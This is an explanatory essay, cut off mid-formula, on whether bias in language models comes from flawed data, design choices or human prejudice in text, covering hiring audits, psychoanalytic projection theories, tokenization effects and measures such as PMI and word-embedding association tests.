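# Is AI Bias a Projection of Human Society or a Technical Defect?

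## What is AI bias, and what are the rival explanations of it?

The kind of AI bias that matters most in public debate is a systematic difference in how an AI system describes, judges or treats people because of the group they belong to. Researchers have found it in face recognition, health care and hiring software. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of human writing, so when one of them treats men and women differently, the cause may be an engineering mistake, or the model may have correctly learned what people wrote.

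Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and then studied how models screened them. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a sorting program could identify the intended gender from the remaining text with 81 percent accuracy. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an outside expert at Toulouse Business School, discusses the main figures in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In occupations where women are fewer than 10 percent of workers, a woman's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower. Scores in the most segregated occupations differed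 by only about 2.7 percent, but a difference that small can decide who makes the cut, and software can apply it to thousands of applications.

Men fared worse in occupations where they are the minority. The two effects cancelled out, so the average gap across all occupations was close to zero. Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, and it may explain some of the contradictions. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested several mid-sized open-source models on 332,044 real job advertisements and found the same split between male-dominated and female-associated work, but most of their models also favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on identical résumés with different names or pronouns. The models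 were 14.46 percent more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, yet most offered the women lower pay. None of these results can be described simply as bias against women.

### Two senses of the word

Statisticians use "bias" for a systematic departure from a true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ an estimate of it, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Suppose that the average wage in some trade is $5,000 a month and a model's estimates average $4,900. The bias is −$100. If the model makes the same error for everybody, it has a statistical bias and treats no group worse than another.

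In the social sense, bias means unequal treatment. An auditor can measure it by giving a model the same résumés twice, once with men's names and once with women's, and subtracting one average score from the other. This method relies on the judgement that the name should make no difference, but it doesn't require a résumé's true score, which nobody knows.

A system can be biased in the social sense and unbiased in the statistical one. For example, suppose a model perfectly predicts which applicants a prejudiced employer will choose. Its predictions have no systematic error, but anyone who uses them to pick applicants will repeat the employer's prejudice. Whether to call the model defective depends on its purpose. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) similarly distinguishes deviation from an objective truth from deviation from a chosen standard, such as a distribution of data or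 a norm of fairness. Under the second definition, people have to choose a standard before they can identify bias.

### How developers make a language model

The explanations of bias trace it to different stages of a model's production. In the first stage, developers assemble a corpus, the body of text, images or records from which the model will learn. For a large language model, much of this comes from the internet, and people decide which sites and languages to include and what to filter out.

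Software then cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the forecast a little better. Written out for a text of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the quantity that the procedure tries to make small is

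loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to what the writer wrote. The formula does not measure truth or fairness, so predicting an insult accurately lowers the loss just as predicting a recipe accurately does.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training. They train the model further on examples of good answers and often ask human raters which of several answers is best. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these ratings to train a second model to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The raters' instructions and their own views therefore matter a good deal. Developers may also write rules for the model's conduct.

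The last stage is use, when a company puts the model into a product, writes standing instructions for it and chooses an output rule, which turns the model's probabilities into words. The same model will give different text if the rule always picks the most likely token than if it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probability.

### Where bias enters

Researchers were asking where bias arises in such a process before language models existed. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a classification that researchers still use. They counted a computer system as biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly, so neither a random glitch nor a consistent error that harms nobody unfairly qualifies. They divided bias by origin into pre-existing, technical and emergent.

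Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that existed before the software. "Bias in Computer Systems" gives the example of a program that automated decisions under the British Nationality Act of 1981. The Act treated a man as the father only of his legitimate children and a woman as the mother of all of hers. The program followed the Act accurately, so debugging it would not have removed the bias.

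Technical bias comes from the way a system works. One example is language models' sensitivity to order. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for a job, and presented each pair twice with the names swapped to separate the effect of a gendered name from everything else. The "positional" bias of the title is a preference for a CV because of its place in the prompt. This preference does not depend on who the applicant is, but it could become a group bias if, say, an employer always listed applicants alphabetically and surnames differed between ethnic groups.

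Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the people or the setting differ from what the designers assumed. A screening model trained on one country's hiring records might work reasonably well there, but when a firm adopts it abroad, it might score applicants too low because their degrees and career paths were rare in those records.

Researchers since then have not agreed on what "bias" means. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, searched scholarly databases and conference proceedings for the word and narrowed 16,464 hits to 6,520 articles on AI. They ran the abstracts through topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together, and kept the topics that stayed stable over three runs. Human coders removed the incoherent or irrelevant topics, and the team sorted the remaining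 eighteen into four themes: algorithmic bias (five topics), application-specific bias (six), data bias (four), and social and ethical bias (three).

These themes reflect two conceptions of bias. In the technical conception, bias is persistent inaccuracy that engineers can measure and reduce. In the sociotechnical conception, it is a departure from equal or fair outcomes between social groups, and it arises from the software together with the institutions around it. Jarrahi and colleagues associate the algorithmic and application-specific themes mainly with the first conception, and the data and social themes with the second. They argue that technical methods help but cannot deal with bias on their own.

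The finding that researchers use the word "bias" in different ways seems solid, but the mapping of themes onto conceptions seems weaker. A search for "bias" also returns work on the adjustable number in a neural network that engineers call a bias, and on the "bias field", a smooth distortion in MRI scans. Two of the four topics under data bias, which the study places on the sociotechnical side, concern the training speed of image-recognition networks and the steering of search algorithms. According to the study, researchers on those topics pay little attention to social consequences. So the figures do not show how many researchers hold each view of *social* bias.

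### Four accounts

For social bias in particular, four explanations compete.

According to the data-fault account, bias comes from data that misrepresent the world. The data may include too few examples of some group (representation bias) or rely on a poor proxy for what they are meant to measure (measurement bias). Past hiring decisions, for example, are a doubtful measure of competence.

The design account attributes AI bias to choices developers made while building the system, such as the text encoding, the training objective, the rule for choosing outputs, and the instructions to raters. Two teams could start with the same corpus and produce models that are biased to different degrees or in opposite directions.

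According to the social-reflection account, AI bias comes from unequal institutions and attitudes, and the data that record them may be perfectly accurate. Jarrahi and colleagues classify this as "historical bias", which can arise even with perfect sampling. In practice, it is often hard to tell a skewed sample from an accurate record of an unequal society.

The projection account is a psychoanalytic form of the social-reflection account. It holds that people disown feelings they cannot accept and attribute them to others in speech and writing, and that models learn these attributions. On this account, the text accurately records what people feel and imagine about a group but may misrepresent the group itself.

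Each explanation can be applied to a woman whose résumé is less likely to pass the first screen for a job in a trade where nine in ten workers are men.

A defender of the data-fault account would look at the model's training data. Perhaps few web pages describe the women who work in the trade, so the model has learned little about what a strong female applicant looks like. If the data included past hiring records, they would show whom employers chose, and employers may have passed over women who would have done the job well.

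A defender of the design account would look at what developers did with the corpus, and could point out that the direction of bias varies between audits. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they hypothesise that post-training meant to correct bias was responsible. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes a research summary describing an audit of more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and over-corrected in favour of Black women. Carrasco Farré reports that in the November 2026 experiment, telling the models to favour women moved scores by more than 20 percent, many times the original gap. Such a large change from one line of instruction suggests that the scores depend partly on how people set the system up.

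The social-reflection account starts from the fact that the trade is nine-tenths male. On this account, the model has learned a true regularity about who does this work and wrongly applied it to an individual. Carrasco Farré reads the experiment this way and compares AI to a mirror of the labour market. This reading also fits his observations that the models penalised men in mostly female occupations and that asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing.

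Someone who favours the projection account would ask why people write about women in the trade as they do. Perhaps men in the trade find it hard to admit their own fear of failing at difficult or dangerous work, and instead describe women as fragile or unreliable. Those descriptions appear in jokes, forum posts and fiction, which enter the corpus and eventually affect a score. On this account, the number of women in the trade matters less than the emotional needs people meet by picturing them this way.

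These explanations are more compatible than their defenders sometimes imply, because they concern different stages of one process. Projection, if it happens, shapes what people write. Sampling determines how much of that writing enters the corpus, and design determines how a model uses it. The explanations conflict only over particular facts, such as whether a corpus understates the share of women in a trade. But a corpus can state that share correctly and still contain hardly any descriptions of women doing the work.

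It may not be possible to divide the gap between its causes. Suppose the model rates the woman lower only because the corpus associates the trade with men *and* post-training left that association in place. Removing either condition would close the whole 4.8-point gap, so it makes no sense to assign half of it to each. An experimenter can instead change one link, hold the others fixed and see whether the gap changes.

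## What does it mean to say that society projects itself into AI?

The projection account borrows its central idea from clinical psychoanalysis, but writers on AI have changed that idea considerably. In ordinary speech, people project when they assume that others feel as they do. Psychoanalysts usually reserve the word for cases where people disown a feeling and attribute it to someone else.

### Projection and projective identification

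Sigmund Freud described projection in *Psycho Analytic Notes on an Autobiographical Account of a Case of Paranoia* (1911), a study of Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who believed that his doctor, Paul Flechsig, was persecuting him. In Freud's account, a person suppresses an inner perception, and its content then enters awareness in a distorted form, as if it came from outside. In delusions of persecution, the distortion turns love into hate. On this reading, Schreber had been attached to Flechsig, suppressed the attachment, and then experienced Flechsig as an enemy.

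Freud was tentative about this. He noted that projection plays a different part in different forms of paranoia, and that healthy people also project when they look outside themselves for the causes of certain sensations. A few pages later he corrected his wording. He now thought that the person abolishes the feeling internally and it then returns from outside, rather than being suppressed and travelling outwards. He put off a thorough study, and his editors found no trace that he ever wrote one.

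Melanie Klein, who worked with young children, popularised the term "projective identification" after 1946. Taipale (2026) explains in *Potential communications* that Klein had in mind an infant who splits off its distress and unconsciously imagines putting it into the mother, who then seems to be the bad thing herself. For Klein, this happened entirely within the infant's mind, and the real mother might feel nothing. Later analysts also applied the idea to good and loving feelings, so both idealising and hating a group can count as projection.

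Wilfred Bion redefined projective identification as a process between two people. An infant's cry puts real pressure on its mother. If all goes well, she takes the distress in, makes sense of it and gives it back in a form the infant can bear. Thomas Ogden described the same process in 1982 as having three steps. A person imagines putting part of himself into someone else, behaves in ways that press the other person to feel and act accordingly, and then takes the feeling back once the other person has shown that it is bearable.

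Ogden illustrates this pressure with a patient, Mr K., who kept complaining that his analysis was a waste of time and paid his bills later and later. The analyst felt guilty about not giving Mr K. his money's worth, so he found it hard to end sessions on time, and he began to feel greedy for charging at all. Mr K.'s father had left when he was 15 months old, and his mother had silently blamed the departure on the demands he made on her. In Ogden's interpretation, Mr K. could not admit to being greedy and behaved so that the analyst felt greedy in his place.

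Taipale notes that a crying baby can make its caregiver feel its distress without intending to, even unconsciously. An analyst may find it useful to respond as if the cry were a message, but Taipale cautions against concluding that the baby meant to send one. The same caution applies to writing, because readers can pick up the fear or contempt in a post, and a model can pick up its wording, without the writer intending either.

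### Possati and the designers

A theory of AI bias built on these ideas has to identify who disowns the feeling and who, or what, receives it. Luca Possati, a philosopher then at the University of Porto, focused on the people who build AI. He coined the term "algorithmic unconscious" for the interaction between the human unconscious and machines. *Algorithmic unconscious* (Possati, 2020) states that the term does not imply that machines have consciousness, feelings or moods.

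His book, *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021), applies Ogden's sequence to AI. People split off parts of themselves, such as fears, fantasies or the ability to learn, and press a machine to simulate them. If the simulation succeeds, it confirms that the split-off part now exists outside them, and they can begin to take it back. Possati calls this "emotional programming". He accepts that nobody can encode an emotion, but thinks emotions influence how programmers conceive and write their code. In his theory, harmful bias is a failed projective identification, from humans to machines or from one machine to another.

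He therefore expects particular kinds of error to go with particular psychological and social dynamics in the team that built a system, and he proposes group sessions with the engineers alongside a catalogue of the system's bugs and errors. He offers this as a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by giving several teams the same data and task and checking whether the resulting biases differed in the way predicted from the sessions.

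The examples in the book fit the theory less well. One is a face-recognition system that fails on other people's faces because its developers trained it mainly on pictures of white European men. Another is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that repeatedly produced text about violence and terrorism when users asked it to write about Muslims. The training data seem enough to explain both cases, and neither depends on what the engineers felt. Possati also lists the usual causes of bias, including poor training sets, algorithm design and spurious correlations, and it is hard to see what failed projection adds to them.

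Possati anticipates the objection that people also project their anxieties onto other objects, such as religious symbols. He replies that an AI system, unlike a symbol, can respond in a useful and meaningful way. This shows that AI is better suited to projection than a symbol is, but not that projection produced the bias. Possati concedes that a reader who rejects psychoanalysis has no reason to accept the hypothesis.

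### Messina and the corpus

Karyne Messina, a psychoanalyst on the medical staff of Johns Hopkins Medicine, also begins with developers in *When AI Amplifies Gender Bias* (2025). Messina describes a patient, "Sam", who had helped to build a hiring system that was biased against women. In therapy he recognised that he had absorbed doubts about women in technology from the industry, and he came to believe that these doubts had shaped his design. This is weak evidence about what caused the software's bias, because Sam reconstructed his motives afterwards with the help of an analyst who favours this explanation, and nobody compared his system with one built by an engineer who had fewer such doubts.

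The same article discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The bias came from those résumés, regardless of what the engineers thought about women.

By January 2026 Messina had come to locate the projection in the training data. *The Digital Looking-Glass*, her essay for the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA), describes the social media posts, news archives, literature and online discussion that models learn from as "saturated with projective material", including hatred, idealisation, envy and fear. Messina denies that the model has any inner life. She argues that it does not think, repress or fantasise, and that it takes in projections only as statistics. She still uses the term "algorithmic unconscious" for this accumulation of human patterns,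 and criticises Possati for risking anthropomorphism. Possati had already said that he was not attributing feelings to machines, though a section of his book headed "AI needs to sleep too" invites the criticism.

Moving the projection from the designers to the corpus makes the theory more plausible. The designers are a few hundred engineers who did not write the text a model learns from, and their private feelings could hardly explain a bias that appeared in several competing companies' products. But the change also removes much of what Bion and Ogden added to Freud, because Messina's model feels nothing, unlike Mr K.'s analyst, who felt the pressure and struggled with it. The theory is left with projection by the people who write the text, followed by ordinary statistical learning.

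Messina still attributes AI bias partly to developers. The publisher's description of Messina (2026), *Using Psychoanalysis to Understand and Address AI Bias*, refers to the unconscious biases of AI's "human creators", and one endorsement there calls AI bias "not a bug to be fixed". The January essay likewise argues that bias does not originate in machines, and it recommends a psychological remedy over a technical one. It does not estimate how much of a corpus consists of disowned feeling, or compare models trained on more such feeling with models trained on less.

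The wishes that enter a model also come from particular groups of people rather than from society as a whole. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) wrote a psychoanalytic case history of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They read the technical papers, built a chatbot on the model and interviewed it as if it were a subject, which they openly called a fiction. They described the model as a condensation of competing social desires, which its developers must then regulate. Internet users, many of them on Reddit, supplied much of the text. About forty contract workers then wrote and rated answers, and for borderline cases OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A preference for politeness to customers is a social influence, but it does not look like disowned hatred.

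### Boisnard's objection

Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, borrows Possati's title but takes a different view, arguing that some bias arises from the technology itself, whatever anyone felt or intended. The clearest case is the software that cuts text into tokens. It builds its vocabulary from character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words stay whole while Arabic words break into fragments, and an Arabic sentence can need nearly four times as many tokens as its English equivalent. Users who pay by the token then pay more, and their text fills the model's limited working space sooner.

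Boisnard finds a similar effect in pretraining. A small improvement on a token that appears millions of times lowers the total loss far more than the same improvement on a rare one. The model therefore becomes accurate on majority forms of a language but tends to treat minority forms, such as Moroccan Arabic, as noisy versions of the standard, so they fade from the model even though no one has tried to remove them.

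If Boisnard is right, Messina cannot trace all bias to disowned feelings. The broader view that AI reflects society is less affected, because English dominates the sample for historical and economic reasons. Boisnard accepts this and writes that languages without the resources for large digital corpora are disadvantaged again when models learn from existing text. Developers could still have balanced the sample or added Arabic tokens to the vocabulary. Social inequality and a design decision therefore both contribute to the extra tokens, and neither has to involve projection.

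Boisnard insists that his use of "unconscious" is not a metaphor. Eric Anders, a critic of Possati, had objected that the unconscious, as the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan understood it, always exceeds what a formal procedure such as an algorithm can capture. Boisnard answers with a structural definition, under which a system has an unconscious if something shapes its behaviour without anyone thinking it, the system cannot examine that influence, and the influence shows up in symptoms. But a pocket calculator's rounding rule meets all of these conditions, because it affects the results, the calculator cannot inspect it, and it shows up as small errors. Boisnard's points about tokens and rare words do not depend on the word "unconscious".

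### A mirror that distorts

The philosopher Shannon Vallor reaches a conclusion close to Messina's without using psychoanalysis. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she describes AI systems as mirrors of recorded human thought. She explained to New Humanist in autumn 2024 that the algorithm is like the mirror's surface, and the data is like the light that falls on it. The surface determines how the mirror reflects that light. Such a mirror would reflect people's prejudices even if they had written them down openly instead of disowning them.

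Vallor stresses that mirrors "magnify, occlude, and distort", as quoted in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, a review by the organisation MedHum. AI mirrors also reflect only what some people valued enough to record. Vallor still sees some benefit in biased output. She writes that AI makes the scale of racism and sexism "impossible to deny or minimize with a straight face", in a passage quoted in *AI & relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post. This fits poorly with her point about distortion, because if the mirror magnifies, the size of the bias in a model's output is a poor guide to the size of the prejudice in society.

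Reviewers have mostly faulted Vallor's *The AI Mirror* for what it leaves out. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, admires the mirror metaphor but finds little on how models work and few concrete proposals for institutions or designers. *Comment* magazine's reviewer calls the remedies vague and the account of human nature underdeveloped. Technology and Society's *Book Review* judges Vallor most convincing on bias.

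Others dispute the claim that AI only reflects society. Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity theorist David Krakauer that these systems might be minds of an unfamiliar kind, which Vallor doubts. In 2024 she argued that AI does not reason at all, partly because models failed an easy puzzle about taking a goat across a river. Models have improved enormously since then, so that part of her argument is out of date. Her view of bias does not depend on it, because a system that reasons well can still have learned a prejudice.

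The mirror metaphor has a more serious weakness as an explanation. *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, a 2026 paper, proposes that metaphors for language models should make visible the design choices and institutions on which a model depends. The mirror metaphor does this badly, since people looking into a mirror rarely think about who made it. A distorting mirror is also compatible with every possible result. If a model's bias equals that of its training text, we can say the mirror reflected it; if the bias is larger, that the mirror magnified it; and if there is none, that the mirror hid it. The metaphor can explain a result only if we specify in advance how the mirror distorts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, warns against taking any metaphor for AI as literal or exhaustive.

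### When users project onto AI

Users can also project onto a finished system. In *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) point out that users often assign a gender to ChatGPT and similar systems even when the design doesn't explicitly suggest one. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) discuss the perception of AI as White in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*.

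The evidence on robots is unsettled. Scientific American describes a study that Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica K. Barfield published in March 2026, in which participants chose robots for different roles. Their choices followed patterns strong enough to predict which robot would get which role, but participants gave practical reasons for them. The magazine adds that researchers often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race at all.

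These findings concern what users believe about a system and are weak evidence of how it treats people. People might still see a model as White even if it treated every group identically. The findings also don't establish projection in Freud's sense. Someone who pictures AI as White has not necessarily disowned a feeling, and may just have seen a lot of white robots in films and advertisements. The robot study comes closer to showing projection, because the participants' reasons did not match the pattern of their choices. But people can misdescribe a choice for many reasons, including embarrassment.

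Possati conflates the two directions when he attributes both harmful bias and people's inflated ideas about AI to projective identification. The two could reinforce each other, since what people write about AI may end up in a later model's training data. But researchers still have to measure them separately, by examining what models do to find bias and by questioning users to learn their ideas about AI.

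### What is metaphor and what is testable

Only the people who wrote the text in a corpus could be disowning anything, since the corpus itself is a collection of files and has no motives. Ogden's "pressure" has only a loose counterpart in pretraining, because the model has no feeling to contain and nobody gets relief when it learns the pattern.

Other parts of the theory are literal claims that researchers can test. They can count the sentences in a corpus that express hatred, envy or admiration towards a group, and check whether a model trained on that corpus repeats the pattern. They can also test whether people who read biased output become more prejudiced, which would roughly correspond to society taking back in what it projected.

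A sentence does not show why somebody wrote it. Suppose a man writes that women are too fragile for his trade. He may be disowning his own fear of the work, repeating what his father told him, or writing what he has noticed gets a response. The words and their effect on the training loss are the same in each case, so a model would learn the same thing whatever his motive. Experiments on models alone therefore cannot separate the projection account from the plainer view that people write down prejudices they have learned. To separate the two, psychologists would have to study the writers, for instance by making people doubt their own courage and seeing whether they then describe another group as more cowardly.

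Freud's theory creates a further difficulty because it allows a feeling to reverse, from love to hate, when it is projected. What people write about a group may then be the opposite of what they say they feel about it. A theorist who can invoke this reversal at will can explain any result, so it is fairer to compare the model with the text than with people's reported feelings.

### Five tests

The claim that models take their bias from human writing can be put in a form that experiments could contradict. For each association between a group and a trait or occupation, let c be the gap between groups in the corpus and m the same gap in the model's output. If 80 percent of the people whom a corpus describes as nurses are women and 20 percent are men, c is 60 percentage points. If the model makes 95 percent of its fictional nurses women, m is 90. Across many associations, a researcher can then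 fit the line

m = α + βc,

where β is the change in the model's gap for each point of difference in the corpus, and α is the gap that the model shows when the corpus has none. Perfect reflection would give β = 1 and α = 0.

**Bias should track the corpus.** The model should differ more between groups where the text does, so β should be positive. This is the easiest prediction to check and the least decisive, because a correlation can have other causes. For example, raters who share the writers' prejudices might have put the same pattern into the model during post-training.

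**It should change when the corpus changes.** An experimenter can train two models in the same way on two versions of a corpus, one edited to remove or reverse an association. If m is the same in both models, that association in the text did not cause it. Training a large model twice is expensive, but small models are enough for many purposes.

**A projected bias should match its source in size.** In the nursing example, the model widens a 60-point gap to 90, and the corpus alone cannot account for the extra 30. Something in the design must have contributed, perhaps an output rule that favours the most likely word. The model's bias has to be compared with the text, not with employment statistics, because projection implies that people's descriptions of a group depart from the facts.

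**The model's bias should match the direction of the bias in its training text.** A model that learned from text favouring men should favour men. Some of the hiring audits described earlier found models that favoured women. These models seem to fail this test, and post-training is a plausible cause, but confirming the failure would require knowing whether the text about those jobs favoured men or women.

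**Bias should be absent where no human prejudice exists.** If c is zero, m should be zero too. Researchers can invent groups that nobody has ever written about and test whether a model treats their members equally. A consistent preference among such groups would contradict the claim that bias never originates in the machine. Researchers need to choose the names carefully, because if one sounds like a real nationality, the model would apply prejudices about that nationality to the invented group.

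## How does prejudice in text become prejudice in a model?

A language model learns prejudice in the same way that it learns grammar, by adjusting its predictions to fit the text. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 80 percent of them and "he" in the other 20 percent. If the model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the rest, its average loss on that word is

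loss = −0.8 log₂ p − 0.2 log₂(1 − p).

A model that treats the pronouns equally (p = 0.5) has a loss of 1. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.72 when p matches the corpus proportion of 0.8, and rises to 0.92 when p is 0.95. Pretraining therefore moves the model's predictions towards the proportions in the corpus. A perfect fit would give β = 1 in the equation m = α + βc, although finished models sometimes exaggerate the imbalance in the corpus.

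Patterns in the training text affect a model's predictions most when the context leaves the answer open. If an earlier sentence mentions a nurse's beard, a good model will use that clue and predict "he". Without such a clue, it relies on how writers usually refer to nurses and will tend to predict "she". That pattern reflects the fact that most nurses are women, but the model would learn a false and demeaning claim about a group in the same way if many writers repeated it.

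### Measuring which words keep company

Researchers often measure these habits with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x) is the share of text windows (stretches of, say, forty words) that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. If a corpus has 1,000,000 windows, with "nurse" in 1,000, "she" in 50,000 and "he" in 100,000, then "nurse" and "she" would appear together in 50 windows by chance. If they appear together in 200, four times as many, their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. "Nurse" and "he" would appear together in 100 windows by chance, so if they appear together in only 50, their PMI is log₂ ½ = −1.

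PMI can be expressed as a difference in loss. "She" appears in 5 percent of all windows but in 20 percent of those that contain "nurse". When "she" appears in a window with "nurse", a forecaster who ignores "nurse" has a loss of −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32, while one who takes it into account has a loss of 2.32. The difference is 2, which is the PMI. A language model also uses word order and much longer contexts, so PMI captures only part of what it learns.

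PMI is calculated from which words appear together, regardless of what the sentence means. "Women are not fragile" adds to the count for "women" and "fragile" just as the insult does. PMI also corrects for how common each word is. In the example, "she" appears near "nurse" four times as often as "he", but "he" is twice as common in the corpus as a whole, so the PMIs differ by 3, which is a factor of eight on a base-2 log scale. Two researchers could therefore report gaps of different sizes from the same text if one used raw counts and the other used PMI.

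### Word vectors and human associations

Before large language models, researchers studied these patterns in word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Word vectors are based on the idea that words used in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings, according to a tutorial from GESIS, a German social-science institute. An algorithm such as GloVe counts which words occur near each other and gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, so two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence.

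*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) tested such vectors for human prejudices. It used GloVe vectors that the algorithm's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Its benchmark was the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Most people pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones faster than they do the reverse.

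The word-embedding association test replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher when they point in similar directions. Let X and Y be two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and let A and B be two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B,

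and the effect size is

d = [mean s(x, A, B) over X − mean s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the target words.

To check that a result is not due to chance, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the target words into two new groups at random and counts how often the difference is as large as the original.

| Comparison | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
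| European-American or African-American names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names, with career or family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts words, with male or female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young or old people's names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every stereotype they tried. They also tested names from a field experiment in which researchers sent employers almost 5,000 identical résumés, and applicants with European-American names were 50 percent more likely to be offered an interview. The European-American names were also closer to pleasant words than the African-American names were. The team had to drop some African-American names because they were too rare in the corpus, which is a small example of the data-fault account.

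The two columns of the table are not on the same scale. In the vector test, the "subjects" are words, so a score of 1.81 against 0.72 does not mean that the web is more sexist than the people who took the test. The scores are also relative. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that the vectors of both old and young people's names lie closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The effect of 1.21 means only that the association with pleasant words is stronger for young people's names.

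*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes prejudices people state openly with those they hold but don't state. The test therefore cannot show whether the projection account is right that the writers had disowned their hostility.

The method does not always find prejudice. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer word lists and confirmed the racial difference in names, but found no clear difference in the emotions associated with men's and women's names.

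Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with labour statistics. Across 50 American occupations, the association of a job's name with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who were women, which corresponds to explaining 81 percent of the variation. The link was weaker in other tests. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports a regression in which the gender association of occupations in Google News vectors explained 46 percent of the variation in women's share, measured on a logarithmic scale. The occupations, corpus and formula all differed, so the true strength of the link is uncertain.

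Word vectors may not be necessary to find prejudice in text. Caliskan and colleagues reported much weaker results from raw co-occurrence in pilot work, but *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) found that pointwise mutual information (PMI) matched the occupation figures about as well as two kinds of word vector.

Simply counting mentions of gender works badly, however. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) compared how often Wikipedia mentions gender alongside an occupation with women's share of that occupation, and found correlations of at most 0.20. The title suggests this is because people leave out what readers already assume. They rarely write "yellow banana", and they may likewise mention a carpenter's sex mainly when she is a woman. Pronouns are different, since people writing in English use them whether or not the person's sex is surprising.

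The occupational results support the view that bias reflects society, because the vectors matched a real inequality in employment. Labour statistics cannot explain why one group's names came out as less pleasant. The most likely source is what people write about that group, or the unpleasant circumstances in which they mention it.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) originally drew a stronger conclusion in a preprint called *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They argued that nobody could remove prejudice by purely algorithmic means, because it differs from other learned regularities only in its harmful consequences. The published title dropped "necessarily". The experiments had shown that standard methods absorb prejudice from ordinary text, but not that every possible method must.

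### When bias appears during training

Ready-made word vectors do not show when a bias arose. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tracked bias through more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public checkpoints and training data.

The team used two collections of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One sentence in a pair might say that Italy is full of lazy people, and the other that it is full of diligent ones. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length.

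The OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) scored 46.1 percent on CrowS-Pairs before training and 59.7 percent at the end of pretraining. Most of the rise came in about the first half percent of pretraining, with the score reaching 54.9 percent by step 10,000. By step 130,000, 6.8 percent of the way through, it was 58.1 percent.

Before it was trained on any text, the model scored 20.7 percent on religion and 56.9 percent on gender, not the 50 percent one might expect. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its choices presumably depend on accidents such as how many tokens a word breaks into. The change in a score is therefore more informative than its distance from 50. The religion score more than doubled during pretraining, to 43.2 percent, but anyone who saw only the final figure might think the model leaned against religious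 stereotypes.

The model's bias rose along with its general language skill. Across pretraining checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

Yahia and colleagues therefore compared the model with its own corpus. For each pair of sentences they calculated

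ΔPMI = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, opposite word),

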